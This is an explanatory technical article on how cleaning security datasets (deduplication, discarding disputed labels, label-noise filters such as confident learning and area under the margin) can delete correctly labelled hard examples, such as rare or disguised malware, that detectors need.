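# Does cleaning security training data remove the hard cases detectors need?

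## What cleaning removes and what makes a case hard

Data cleaning means deleting or correcting items in a dataset before anyone trains or tests a model on it. Security researchers clean heavily because their raw data contains many near-identical programs, messages whose reviewers disagreed, and labels from tools that make errors. They use the cleaned data to train detectors, which are classifiers that score each item (a program, a message, or a conversation with a language model) for harmfulness and flag it if the score passes a chosen threshold. A detector trained and tested on clean data tends to do well on its tests. It is less clear whether cleaning makes the detector work better in use, because some of the deleted items may be the kind it will later miss or wrongly flag.

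When a researcher uploads an Android app to VirusTotal, the website runs about 70 antivirus engines over the file and returns each engine's verdict. *MH-1M* (2025), a paper on a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, explains that VirusTotal does not combine these verdicts into one. If three engines flag the app as malicious, whoever builds a dataset therefore has to turn "3 of 70" into a label. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about a million apps, counts zero detections as benign and four or more as malware. It discards apps with one to three detections, so this app would be removed before training.

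*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3.2 million files, requires five detections from engines with no known business or data-sharing ties, so it would also discard the app. *Maat* (2020), a study of VirusTotal labelling, mentions researchers who call an app malicious if it has at least three detections, which would make this one malware. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, mention a rule that uses four as the single dividing line, which would make it harmless. The same file on the same day can therefore be labelled malware, labelled harmless or left out, depending on the dataset.

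The number of detections also changes over time. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), 29.6% of programs that VirusTotal had scanned more than once gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. A file with three detections today may therefore be malware that most engines don't yet detect, or it may be a harmless program that looks odd. Raff and Nicholas name both possibilities, and think files in this middle ground are probably the most important and most challenging ones.

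### From a score to an alarm

In *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022) describe training a detector by first turning each app into a list of features, often ones and zeros, such as whether it asks permission to send text messages or calls the function that reads the phone's identity number. Each list is labeled 0 for harmless or 1 for malware, and a learning algorithm fits a function from features to labels. Most methods output a score, and the researcher separately chooses the threshold above which an app is flagged as malware. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

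Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Joyce and colleagues' benchmark detector caught 94.48% of the malware in their test set at a threshold that let it flag 1% of the harmless files. Here is what those two rates would mean for a stream with one malicious file to every hundred harmless ones:

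| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 945 (true positives) | 55 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,000 (false positives) | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Just over half of the 1,945 alarms are false. On the EMBER2024 test set, which has as many harmless files as malicious ones, about 99 in 100 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Two figures summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. PR AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) against the true positive rate. When harmful items are rare, false alarms lower PR AUC much more than ROC AUC. Joyce and colleagues built a challenge set, a test set made only of items known to be difficult, from 6,315 malicious files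 that no engine flagged at first but at least five flagged on a scan a month or more later. On these files and the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test set, their detector scored 0.95 on ROC AUC and 0.57 on PR AUC. On the ordinary test set, both figures were about 0.997.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn that tuning the threshold on the test data gives better results than the detector would achieve in use. They recommend making such choices on a separate validation set.

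### The four cleaning steps

Four operations account for most of the deletions, usually in roughly this order, but the order can vary. Joyce and colleagues, for example, discard disputed files before dropping near-duplicates.

1. Deduplication removes items identical or nearly identical to one already kept. Without it, a large family of copied malware would dominate training at the expense of rarer kinds, and copies in the test set would count one success or failure many times over.
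2. Discarding disputed items removes those on which the labellers, human or automatic, do not sufficiently agree, because a label with weak backing is more likely to be wrong.
3. Noise filtering scores training examples for the chance that their label is wrong and removes the worst-scoring ones, because wrong labels in training cost accuracy.
4. Sanitization removes training items that look anomalous, because an attacker may have planted them.

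Each step requires someone to choose a number. For deduplication, it is a distance. Joyce and colleagues compute a fingerprint for each file, with similar files getting similar fingerprints, and drop any file whose fingerprint is within 30 units of one already chosen from the same week. For a noise filter, it is the removal budget, which is the number or share of examples to delete. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) had no trusted labels from which to justify a single value, so in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* they ran one of their detectors of suspicious labels at five settings, flagging from 1% to 20% of the data.

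The third and fourth steps both look for items that do not fit, but they address different threats. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning by whether the adversary chooses which examples are open to corruption. The adversary makes that choice in a poisoning attack but not under noise, even hostile noise.

All four reasons are good ones, but cleaning steps measure an item's worth only indirectly, through its closeness to another item, labellers' agreement about it, its fit with a model, or its distance from the bulk of the data. A useful item can do badly on any of these.

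### Ambiguous, atypical, evasive, mislabelled

A hard case is an item that a detector tends to get wrong even though a correct label exists or could be argued for. Security has three main kinds of hard case, and a fourth kind of item that resembles them but isn't one.

An example is ambiguous if informed judges or labelling tools disagree about it, as they do about the app with three detections. Molina-Coronado and colleagues call such apps greyware and point out that a detector will encounter them in use whether or not its makers trained it on them.

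An atypical example is correctly labeled but has few similar examples in the data. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 malware families, or groups of related programs, in EMBER2024. Of these, 3,124 had five files or fewer, while 12 families supplied 34% of all the malicious files. A trojan from one of the 3,124 small families is clearly malware, but a detector has few similar files to learn from.

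An evasive example is a harmful item altered or written to pass as harmless. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles its manifest to get past analysis tools. The manifest is the file in which an app declares its permissions and components.

A mislabelled example may be easy to classify. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues work with Google Play data in which an app is labelled "removed" if it vanished from the store between two observations and "stable" if it was still there. Some of these labels are wrong when used to predict which apps break the store's rules. For example, a small game is "removed" if its developer lost interest and withdrew it, and a spam clone is "stable" if Google has not yet caught it.

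*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines some of these differences formally. An item is a pair (x, y) of features and label. Mislabelling changes only the label, giving (x, y*), so the features stay ordinary. An atypical item has features that are rare but possible under the distribution that produced the data. An outlier has features with probability zero under that distribution, so it must have come from somewhere else. The paper therefore treats outliers as candidates for filtering, and atypical items as valid data that one may want to collect more of.

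That advice is sound for someone who can tell the two apart, but this is difficult with a finite dataset, because a kind of file that appears once looks the same whether its true probability is tiny or zero. The scheme also has no separate category for evasive items, and it was tested on images and tabular data, not on data involving an adversary.

A model in training has even less information, mainly the loss, which measures how far its output is from the label it was given. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) plotted the loss of individual images during training and found that the losses of correctly labelled hard images and mislabelled images both start high and are at first nearly indistinguishable. Filters can therefore fail to separate the two.

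The kinds also overlap. The app with three detections is ambiguous by definition. It is also evasive if most engines miss it because its author disguised it, or atypical if they miss it because it is the first of its family. If the app is actually harmless, any dataset that labels it malware at three detections mislabels it.

### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise means labels in the data that differ from the true label. How much harm it does depends on what the errors depend on, and one small formula covers the three cases. Let p be the true probability that a file with given features is malicious, a the share of malicious files that get a "harmless" label, and b the share of harmless files that get a "malicious" one. The probability that such a file carries a "malicious" label is then

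q = b + p(1 − a − b).

A detector trained on the labels can at best learn q, when what its makers want is p.

In the simplest case the noise is independent of everything, and a and b are the same number for every file. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a file with p = 0.9 gets q = 0.74, which is still above one half. Every other file also stays on the same side of one half as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive the general threshold, which is a noise level of (c − 1)/c for c classes.

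Noise may instead depend on the class. For example, malware may be labeled "harmless" more often than harmless files are labeled "malware", with every malware file equally likely to be mislabeled. Then a and b differ, but q still rises with p as long as a and b add up to less than one, the condition that Diochnos gives as standard. The files stay in the right order, so moving the threshold repairs most of the damage.

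The third kind is feature-dependent noise, where a and b vary with the item's features. Suppose the engines miss 60% of the malware that uses some new disguise, so that a = 0.6 and b = 0 for those files, while all other labels are correct. A disguised file with p = 0.9 then has q = 0.36 and ranks below an ordinary file with p = 0.5. No single threshold can correct that ranking. If such files make up 2% of the dataset, only about 1% of all labels are wrong, but a detector that fits the labels perfectly will still tend to miss the disguised malware.

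Oyen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with ten classes and a small neural network. The most harmful pattern of feature-dependent label noise cut accuracy significantly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. In this pattern, the errors fell on items far from the true boundary between classes, where they create a false one.

Security labels tend to be of this third kind because labelling tools rely on the same features that attackers change. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, in 63.5% of malicious Android apps, and other work in which it changed the family label of 60% to 75% of samples. The error rate for labelling programs as malicious or harmless may be quite different. Raff and Nicholas report that engines also raise more false alarms on harmless files that have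 gone through a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program. They add that some engines appear to change their verdicts to match others, which can spread mistakes. Haque and colleagues note that apps with few distinctive features fall near the boundary, where mislabelling is more likely.

The noise that did the most harm in Oyen and colleagues' simulations is more like a well-disguised family with a consistent wrong label than like this last pattern. Real malware data probably contains some of each, in unknown proportions. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most methods for coping with label noise dealt with a simpler kind that does not depend on the item's features.

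Papers use the standard abbreviations for these kinds of noise differently. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues follow the older convention, in which "completely at random" (NCAR), "at random" (NAR) and "not at random" (NNAR) refer, in order, to the three kinds just described. Diochnos classes feature-dependent noise as NAR and reserves NNAR for noise introduced by adversaries.

### Cleaning the test set, cleaning the training set

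Researchers train the detector on one part of their data and measure it on the other. Cleaning the training set changes the detector itself, while cleaning the test set changes only the measured score.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious files, 100 of them disputed, and a detector catches 97% of the clear ones and half of the disputed ones. It catches 873 plus 50 files, a true positive rate of 92.3%. Deleting the disputed files from the test set raises the rate to 97%, although the detector is the same and still misses the same malware. Deleting disputed files from the training set instead produces a new detector, whose scores may shift on every file. It may be better because some wrong labels are gone, or worse because it no longer trains on files near the border between the classes. The test set can show which only if it still includes its own disputed files.

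Arp and colleagues accept cleaning noisy labels in the training data, but say that items with uncertain labels must stay in the test data. They also warn against removing outliers using statistics computed over training and test data together, because the test data's statistics are not available at training time. Common malware pipelines break the rule about uncertain labels. Both LAMDA and EMBER2024 discard disputed files before splitting the data, so the app with three detections is missing from both the training and test sets. The 94.48% in the example above is therefore a rate on undisputed files only.

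Disputed items are hard to use in a test because they lack trustworthy labels. Settling the labels by hand is slow. Raff and Nicholas cite an estimate that an expert needs around ten hours to characterise one malicious program. Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until the labels settle, and the EMBER2024 challenge set is in effect a product of waiting, but it contains only malware. EMBER2024 has no such set for the other kind of disputed item, harmless programs that look malicious, so it offers no matching test of the false alarms they would cause.

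## How label-noise filters confuse hard examples with wrong labels

Removing disputed files from a training set still leaves wrong labels, because engines or moderators can agree on a mistake. Researchers use noise filters to find these labels without checking every item by hand. A filter can use only the features and the given labels, so most filters train a model on the data and score each item by how badly its label fits the model's output or the labels of similar items. A wrong label fits badly, but so does a correct label on an item that looks unlike the rest of its class.

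Two hypothetical files are both labelled "malicious". One is a trojan hidden inside a copy of a popular game. It belongs to a family of five files, and its label is correct. The other is a harmless game that a labelling tool got wrong. Nearly all the features of both files are typical of harmless games, so in this example the model gives each a 0.1 probability of being malicious throughout training.

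### Five filters

The simplest filter, small-loss selection, computes each item's loss L = −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the item's label y. It drops a chosen share of items with the largest loss and keeps the rest. A large neural network can eventually memorise even random labels, which brings every loss close to zero, so the filter has to measure the loss early, when the model has learned little beyond the common patterns. At that stage, rare trojans and mislabelled items both have a high loss because few other items in the data support their labels.

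Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each probability with a threshold for its class. Their method has four steps.

1. Split the data into parts, train on all but one and score the part left out, so that no item's probabilities come from a model that trained on it.
2. For each class j, set a threshold t(j) equal to the average probability of j among the items labelled j.
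3. For each item labelled i, find the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are any, take the most probable one, j, as the suspected true class and add one to cell (i, j) of a table.
4. Treat the items in cells where i and j differ as suspected errors.

With thresholds of 0.92 for malicious and 0.85 for harmless, both invented files fall in the cell "labelled malicious, probably harmless". An item with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 reaches neither threshold and stays out of the table, so this method is less likely to remove ambiguous items than atypical or evasive ones. The paper also describes rules that protect ambiguous items less well, because they use the table only to estimate how many labels are wrong and then delete that many of the worst-scoring items. One such rule is the default in the *filter* module of Cleanlab, the software that implements the method.

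Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds exactly the wrong labels when, among other conditions, the model's errors never push a probability across its threshold. An error here is any departure from an ideal in which an item's probabilities depend only on its true class, so that every trojan would get the same score. Hard examples depart far from that ideal. The proof also assumes that label noise depends only on the class, which is often untrue of security labels.

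Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, follow the model's raw class scores, called logits, through early training. At epoch t (one pass through the data), the margin of an item with label y is

M(t) = z(t, y) − the largest z(t, i) among the other classes i,

where z is the logit. The area under the margin is the average of M(t) over the epochs. If a photograph of a bird carries the label "dog", training on that photograph raises its "dog" logit, while training on all the similar, correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" logit. The birds win for most of training and the average comes out negative. A dog of an uncommon breed still resembles other dogs, so its average is usually positive, only smaller. The hidden trojan is worse off than the uncommon dog because it resembles harmless games more than it resembles other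 malware.

To set a cut-off without trusted labels, Pleiss and colleagues move a random 1/(c + 1) of the data into a made-up extra class, where c is the number of real classes, so they know these labels are wrong. They then delete any remaining item whose area under the margin is at or below the 99th percentile for the moved items, and repeat the procedure to check the items they had moved. They tested this on photographs in 10 to 1,000 classes. With only two classes, as in most detectors, this method would give a third of the data a false label in each run.

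Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability of the given label at each of E epochs and take its mean and standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) Σ p(e, y)  and  σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p(e, y) − μ)²].

A "data map" plots each item's mean against its deviation. Most items have a high mean and a low deviation, and the model learns them easily. Items with a low mean and a low deviation are suspected of being mislabelled, because the model keeps rejecting their labels. To test this, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. A small classifier that used only the mean separated flipped from unflipped items perfectly, but the researchers had flipped only easy items, so this result shows little about whether the method can tell a wrong label from a hard item. Two of the researchers also relabelled a sample of the original data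 by hand. Of the items that the classifier flagged, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in a set of sentence pairs were mislabelled or ambiguous. The rest had correct labels and clear answers. These percentages also count ambiguous items as successes for the filter, although a detector may need them.

Both scores also work without a neural network. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) applies them to a model that adds decision trees one at a time, treating each tree as an epoch.

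The fifth filter, as used in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), computes the share of an item's K nearest neighbours whose label differs from its own. K is the square root of the number of items with the same label as the item, rounded down, so with 10,000 files labelled malicious, K is 100. The hidden trojan has only four relatives, so even if all four are among its 100 nearest neighbours, the other 96 may well be harmless games.

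Here are the scores for the two invented files, next to an easy trojan that the model puts at 0.95 throughout:

| | Easy trojan, label correct | Hidden trojan, label correct | Harmless game, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Confident learning's suspected class | malicious | harmless | harmless |
| Area under the margin | 2.94 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Mean probability of the given label | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
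| Neighbours with a different label | near 0% | 96% | 100% |

Four of the five filters cannot separate the hidden trojan from the mislabelled game, and the gap in the last row is too small to rely on. Real files would differ more, because a model's output on them changes during training, and newer filters try to use those changes.

### Why most deletions can be mistakes

The damage this does depends on how many labels are wrong. For example, a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 items might have 5,000 that are mislabelled, 5,000 that are hard but correctly labelled, and 90,000 that are easy and correctly labelled.

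| | Items | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 5,000 | 4,900 | 98% |
| Hard, label correct | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Easy, label correct | 90,000 | 5,400 | 6% |
| Total | 100,000 | 14,300 | 14.3% |

The filter flags nearly every wrong label, 80% of the hard cases, and 6% of the easy items. Only 4,900 of the 14,300 flagged items (34%) are mislabeled. Deleting all the flagged items cuts wrong labels from 5% of the data to about 0.1%, and hard cases from 5% to about 1.2%.

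Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from three numbers. If m is the share of labels that are wrong, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake, then

precision = rm / (rm + f(1 − m)).

In the illustration, r is 0.98 and f is about 0.099. With those fixed, the filter's precision rises to 87% if 40% of the labels are wrong and drops to 9% if 1% are. The order of the cleaning steps therefore matters. A team that has already discarded disputed files has probably removed many of its wrong labels, so the noise filter that comes next runs at a lower m and a larger share of its deletions are mistakes.

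Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fit this pattern for both planted and real errors. When Northcutt and colleagues planted wrong labels, 67% to 70% of the flags from the four-step version were right with 20% of labels wrong, and 77% to 78% were right with 40% wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller ran confident learning on the original test labels of ten popular datasets, including CIFAR-10. Five paid workers looked at each of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 images and confirmed 54 errors, or 20% of the flags. One wrongly flagged image was a correctly labeled airplane photographed from inside the cockpit, a very unusual view.

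Across all ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags. The share of wrong labels does not fully explain how often flags are correct, since workers confirmed 82 of 93 flags in a collection of newsgroup posts where only about 1% of the labels were wrong. Filters can do well on rare errors if the data has few hard items that look like them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used labels from many people per image in CIFAR-10 and found that the images confident learning flagged as mislabeled did not closely match those people found uncertain.

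A filter that deletes many correct labels can still lower a model's average error. Pleiss and colleagues ran their margin filter on the original training data of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It removed 13% of the images, and test error fell from 33.0% to 31.8%. In the *Pervasive Label Errors* study, workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the CIFAR-100 test labels. If the training labels are about as good, something like half of the deleted images had defensible labels. A rival filter that removed 27% of the same data raised the error to 38.2%. On ImageNet, a much larger and carefully labelled set of photographs, the margin filter removed 2.7% of the images and the error barely changed, from 24.2% to 24.4%. These errors are averages over test sets made up mostly of ordinary images, so they don't measure the filters' effect on hard ones.

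### Removal-budget confounding

Chen and colleagues directly measured how many clean images a filter deletes. They corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Nine in ten of the corrupted images got a random wrong label, and the rest became composite pictures that belong to no class. The filter scored every image on its disagreement with its neighbours, its distance from the centre of its cluster, and how difficult it was for the model during training. A statistical model then used these scores to sort the images into two, three or four groups. The filter kept the group with the highest share of clean images and deleted the others.

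At 5% corruption the results were as follows. The numbers of deleted images follow from the paper's rates and the roughly 47,500 clean images.

| Groups | Images deleted | Clean images wrongly deleted | Corrupted images caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 7,350 | 10.3% | 98.4% | 33.5% |
| 3 | about 16,600 | 29.7% | 99.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | about 18,100 | 32.8% | 99.8% | 13.8% |

Even the mildest setting deleted two clean images for every corrupted one, similar to the invented example above. The harsher settings deleted around a third of the clean data to catch another 1.4% of the corrupted images.

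The two-group version deletes fewer images than the four-group version, which is why it seems better in the table at telling clean images from corrupted ones. The paper calls this effect removal-budget confounding. To check for it, Chen and colleagues ranked all the images by risk under each of the three settings and deleted the same number each time, the roughly 7,350 that the two-group version removes. Precision was then 33.5% to 33.6% for all three, so the rankings were equally good near the top and the settings differed only in how far down the list they cut.

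The effect can also make a new method look like an improvement. Chen and colleagues redesigned their cleaner to protect images that are clean but difficult, adding a distance score and a fourth group and keeping two groups instead of one. Wrongful deletions fell to roughly a third of the three-group figure, and precision rose by about 20 percentage points. But the old scores with four groups, two of them kept, did slightly better than the redesign. When every version removed the same number of images, the advantage disappeared, and the change in budget accounted for 100% to 118% of the old scores' gain from the fourth group. (It can exceed 100% because the ranking itself got slightly worse.)

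Dropping the difficulty score might spare hard examples, since that score singles them out, but the filter needed it to find the wrong labels. The version without it seemed best at low and moderate corruption when each version used its own cut-off. But when the researchers moved the cut-off so that it caught as many corrupted images as the others, it deleted over three times as many clean ones at 5% corruption.

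Matching the budget did not remove every difference. With 40% of the images corrupted, the four-group version caught 98% of them while deleting about 14% of the clean images, whereas the two-group version had to delete about 80% of the clean images to catch as many. On CIFAR-10 at 5% corruption, PR AUC, which covers the whole ranking, was 0.57 for two groups and 0.38 for four. On ImageNet-100, a second set of photographs, it was only 0.28 for two groups at the same corruption rate. ROC AUC was above 0.9 in all of these cases except one, at 0.89, so anyone looking only at ROC AUC would have missed the problem.

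Chen and colleagues then looked at which clean images the cleaner deleted. They called a clean image hard if it ranked among the most difficult 20% of all images with its label, including corrupted ones. Hard images made up 53.3% of the wrongful deletions at 5% corruption and 73.8% at 10%, although at most about 22% of the clean images were hard. Their share was 12.0% at 20% corruption and 0.12% at 40%, so hard images account for the errors mainly when wrong labels are rare. Part of the fall probably comes from the definition, because corrupted images are difficult too and fill more of the top 20% as they become more common. The 5% corruption figure also depends heavily on the cut-off: it is 18.2% if "hard" means the top 10% and 81.3% if it means the top 30%. The measure of difficulty is also close to one of the cleaner's own scores, so some overlap between hard images and deleted images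 is expected.

The study tested one kind of cleaner and one network on two sets of photographs with mostly random label errors. It also used the true labels to choose which group to keep, which a real user could not do, although a rule that kept the lowest-risk group made the same choice when there were two or three groups. The warning about budgets applies more widely, because any filter that sets its own cut-off also determines how much data is deleted. Cleanlab's module has a setting for the fraction of suspected errors to return, so it is easy to compare filters at equal budgets.

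### Trying to tell hard from mislabelled

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built datasets in which they knew which items were hard. They took photographs in 200 classes and made some classes hard by giving them few images, giving them more varied images, or nudging their images towards the boundary with another class. They then gave random wrong labels to about 20% of the data. Loss rose and the model's confidence fell both with hardness and with the share of wrong labels, so neither measure could separate hard examples from wrongly labeled ones.

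One paper proposed measuring the distance between an item's internal representation in the network and the average representation of all items with the same label, taken when the model first gets half of the labels right during training. In its experiments, this distance grew with the share of wrong labels but not with hardness. The proposed filter combines the distance with the share of epochs in which the model predicted the given label, sorts the items into three clusters and deletes one. The table compares this filter with two others. Each cell gives the share of wrong labels caught, then the share of hard examples kept.

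| Filter | Few images | Varied images | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin, deleting half the data | 86%, 0.1% | 90%, 37% | 99%, 51% |
| Loss summed over training | 52%, 12% | 63%, 69% | 97%, 70% |
| Distance and prediction record | 46%, 61% | 43%, 68% | 68%, 77% |

The margin filter in the top row kept only one in a thousand hard examples for rare classes, partly because this version always deletes half the data. Pleiss and colleagues would instead use their planted labels to choose the cut-off. The other two rows allow a fairer comparison. In the dataset with rare classes, the summed-loss filter kept 25,600 of 31,000 images and the new method kept 25,700. The new method kept five times as many hard examples but caught slightly fewer wrong labels. With varied images, the two again kept similar numbers of images, but the summed-loss filter caught more wrong labels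 and kept as many hard examples.

The gain is real for rare classes but may not carry over to rare malware. Forouzesh and Thiran's rare images had their own class, so they could be close to its average. A malware family of five files normally shares the label "malicious" with thousands of other programs, and it may be far from the average of those programs. The new method also beat the best rival by less than half a percentage point of accuracy on two photograph collections with real labelling mistakes.

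Some wrong labels look easy, so separating hard examples from mislabelled ones is only part of the problem. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10 images, 40% of them with wrong labels, where the chance of an error depended on what the image looked like. They recorded when a model first predicted each image's given label in two successive epochs, and split the 20,000 mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest. They then added each group separately to the 30,000 clean images and trained a new model on each mixture. About 12% of the labels in every mixture were wrong, but the models trained with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest accuracy.

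These early-learned errors resemble the class they are wrongly labelled as. One example is an airplane against a large area of sea, labelled "ship". Yuan and colleagues measured whether each image was closer to the centre of its wrong class or its true class. With 20% of the labels wrong, 53.8% of the early-learned errors were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the other errors.

Small-loss selection keeps some mislabelled examples because the model agrees with their labels early in training. In one comparison, Yuan and colleagues set it to keep 60% of the CIFAR-10 data, the true share of correct labels, and about 11% of the labels it kept were wrong. Because the filter removed as many examples as there were wrong labels, each wrong label it kept meant a correct one was deleted. That works out to about a sixth of the wrong labels kept and about a ninth of the correct ones deleted.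 A filter can therefore delete correctly labelled hard examples and keep the most harmful errors.

Early Cutting, the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, rechecks the early-learned items with a later version of the model. It deletes those on which the model has a high loss, confidently predicts a class other than the label, and is little affected by small changes in the image. In four tests with different kinds of noise, it deleted between 98 and 300 extra images, of which 46% to 95% were mislabelled, and accuracy was 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with the same selection method alone. The overall share of wrong labels in the selected data hardly changed, and in one test it rose slightly, so the number of remaining errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. Yuan and colleagues tested only images, and they warn that with very uneven classes the method may delete correct examples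 of rare ones.

Disguised malware can be a more extreme case. Suppose 1,000 malicious files use a new disguise, and the engines miss 950 of them, so those are labelled harmless and the other 50 are labelled correctly. If a model can recognise the disguise but can't otherwise tell these files apart, it will learn to give each of them a 0.95 probability of being harmless. The 950 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.05 and the 50 correct ones a loss of 3.0. Small-loss selection removes the correctly labelled files, and so does confident learning if its threshold for harmless is 0.85. Early Cutting doesn't help, because it needs the later model's predictions to differ from the wrong labels. After cleaning, every remaining file with this disguise is labelled harmless.

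This depends on the engines missing nearly all of the files. If they miss only 60%, the model's probability that a file is harmless is about 0.6. That is below confident learning's threshold, so the method keeps the correct labels. Small-loss selection still ranks the correct labels as more suspicious than the wrong ones.

### From photographs to programs and messages

Most of this evidence comes from photographs whose labels researchers flipped at random. Random errors are the easiest to find because a random label rarely suits the item. Pleiss and colleagues also tested systematic errors, where wrong labels moved items from each class to one particular other class. Their filter still worked well with 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong. At 40%, test error after filtering was 41.3%, hardly better than the 43.7% without filtering and far worse than the 16.0% of the best competing method. Label errors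 for a two-class detector are always systematic in a similar way, because a mislabelled malicious file can only be labelled harmless. Error rates of 40% are probably unusual for a whole security dataset, but the rate within a single disguised malware family could be that high.

Filters have given weaker results on text. Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, applied the area under the margin to film reviews and to sentences labelled as grammatical or not. When they planted wrong labels in the reviews, the filter caught about 60% to 65% of them but also removed many correctly labelled reviews. With 20% of labels flipped, filtering raised accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.9%. It made almost no difference on the original reviews, and on the grammar data, filtering at the recommended cut-off did worse than not filtering.

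This may be because the grammar data contains clusters of nearly identical sentences with different labels, such as "Did his having played the piano surprise you?", which is acceptable, and "Did that he played the piano surprise you?", which is not. The model relied on the shared words and tended to predict one label for the whole cluster, so correctly labelled sentences with the other label got negative margins. Talukdar and colleagues argue that photographs suit the filter better because images of different classes look less alike. They inspected the clusters by eye and did not measure the similarity, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the filter would probably have the same problem with malware data, where an attacker may change only a small part of a legitimate app.

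Sarcasm caused a similar failure in product reviews. Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning with a simple model that averages the words of a review. Most of the reviews it ranked as likeliest to be mislabeled were plausible errors, but they also included "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the reviewer had given one star and the method predicted should have five. A filter using a model this simple would presumably also flag abuse written in friendly words as mislabeled. A better language model might avoid the mistake.

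Software can limit the damage to rare items only if the labels identify them. Cleanlab, for example, lets users set a minimum number of examples to keep in each class, so that pruning does not empty a rare one. If a dataset is labelled only "malicious" and "harmless", that minimum applies only to those two large classes, and a filter can still delete every file from a small malware family.

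## What a classifier loses when correctly labelled hard examples are deleted

If a filter deletes a family of five malicious files from a dataset of 100,000, it removes 0.005% of the data, so the detector may not get noticeably worse. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that small losses of this kind can add up. He modelled each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, just as photographs of birds include many species seen from many angles. A learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and often can't predict its label without having seen an example from it.

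In a sample of n items, some kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all data, a learner that memorizes its label will classify that 1/n of future data correctly. If the kind is so rare that it will almost never appear again, memorizing its label gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from one example which case it is facing, so it has to memorize the useless labels along with the useful ones.

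In its simplest form the theorem is

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n draws. As a formula,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

with α the frequency of a kind picked at random. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

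Suppose a team collects 100,000 malicious files. Common families supply 93% of all malware, 5,000 rare families supply 5% (one file in 100,000 each), and one-offs that will never recur supply the other 2%. On average, about 1,840 of the rare families don't appear in the collection, 1,320 appear more than once, and 1,840 appear exactly once. Together with about 2,000 one-offs, the families that appear once give the team 3,840 files that are the only one of their kind. About 48% of these files belong to families that will appear again, so τ, the average share of future malware that each file's family supplies, is 0.48/100,000. If a filter deletes all 3,840 files and the detector then misses the 1,840 rare families among them, it misses an extra 1.84% of future malware.

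Feldman's calculation uses a Zipf distribution, where the i-th most common kind of example has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of samples. In a two-class problem, a learner that guesses on these samples has an error 4 percentage points above the best achievable 8.5%.

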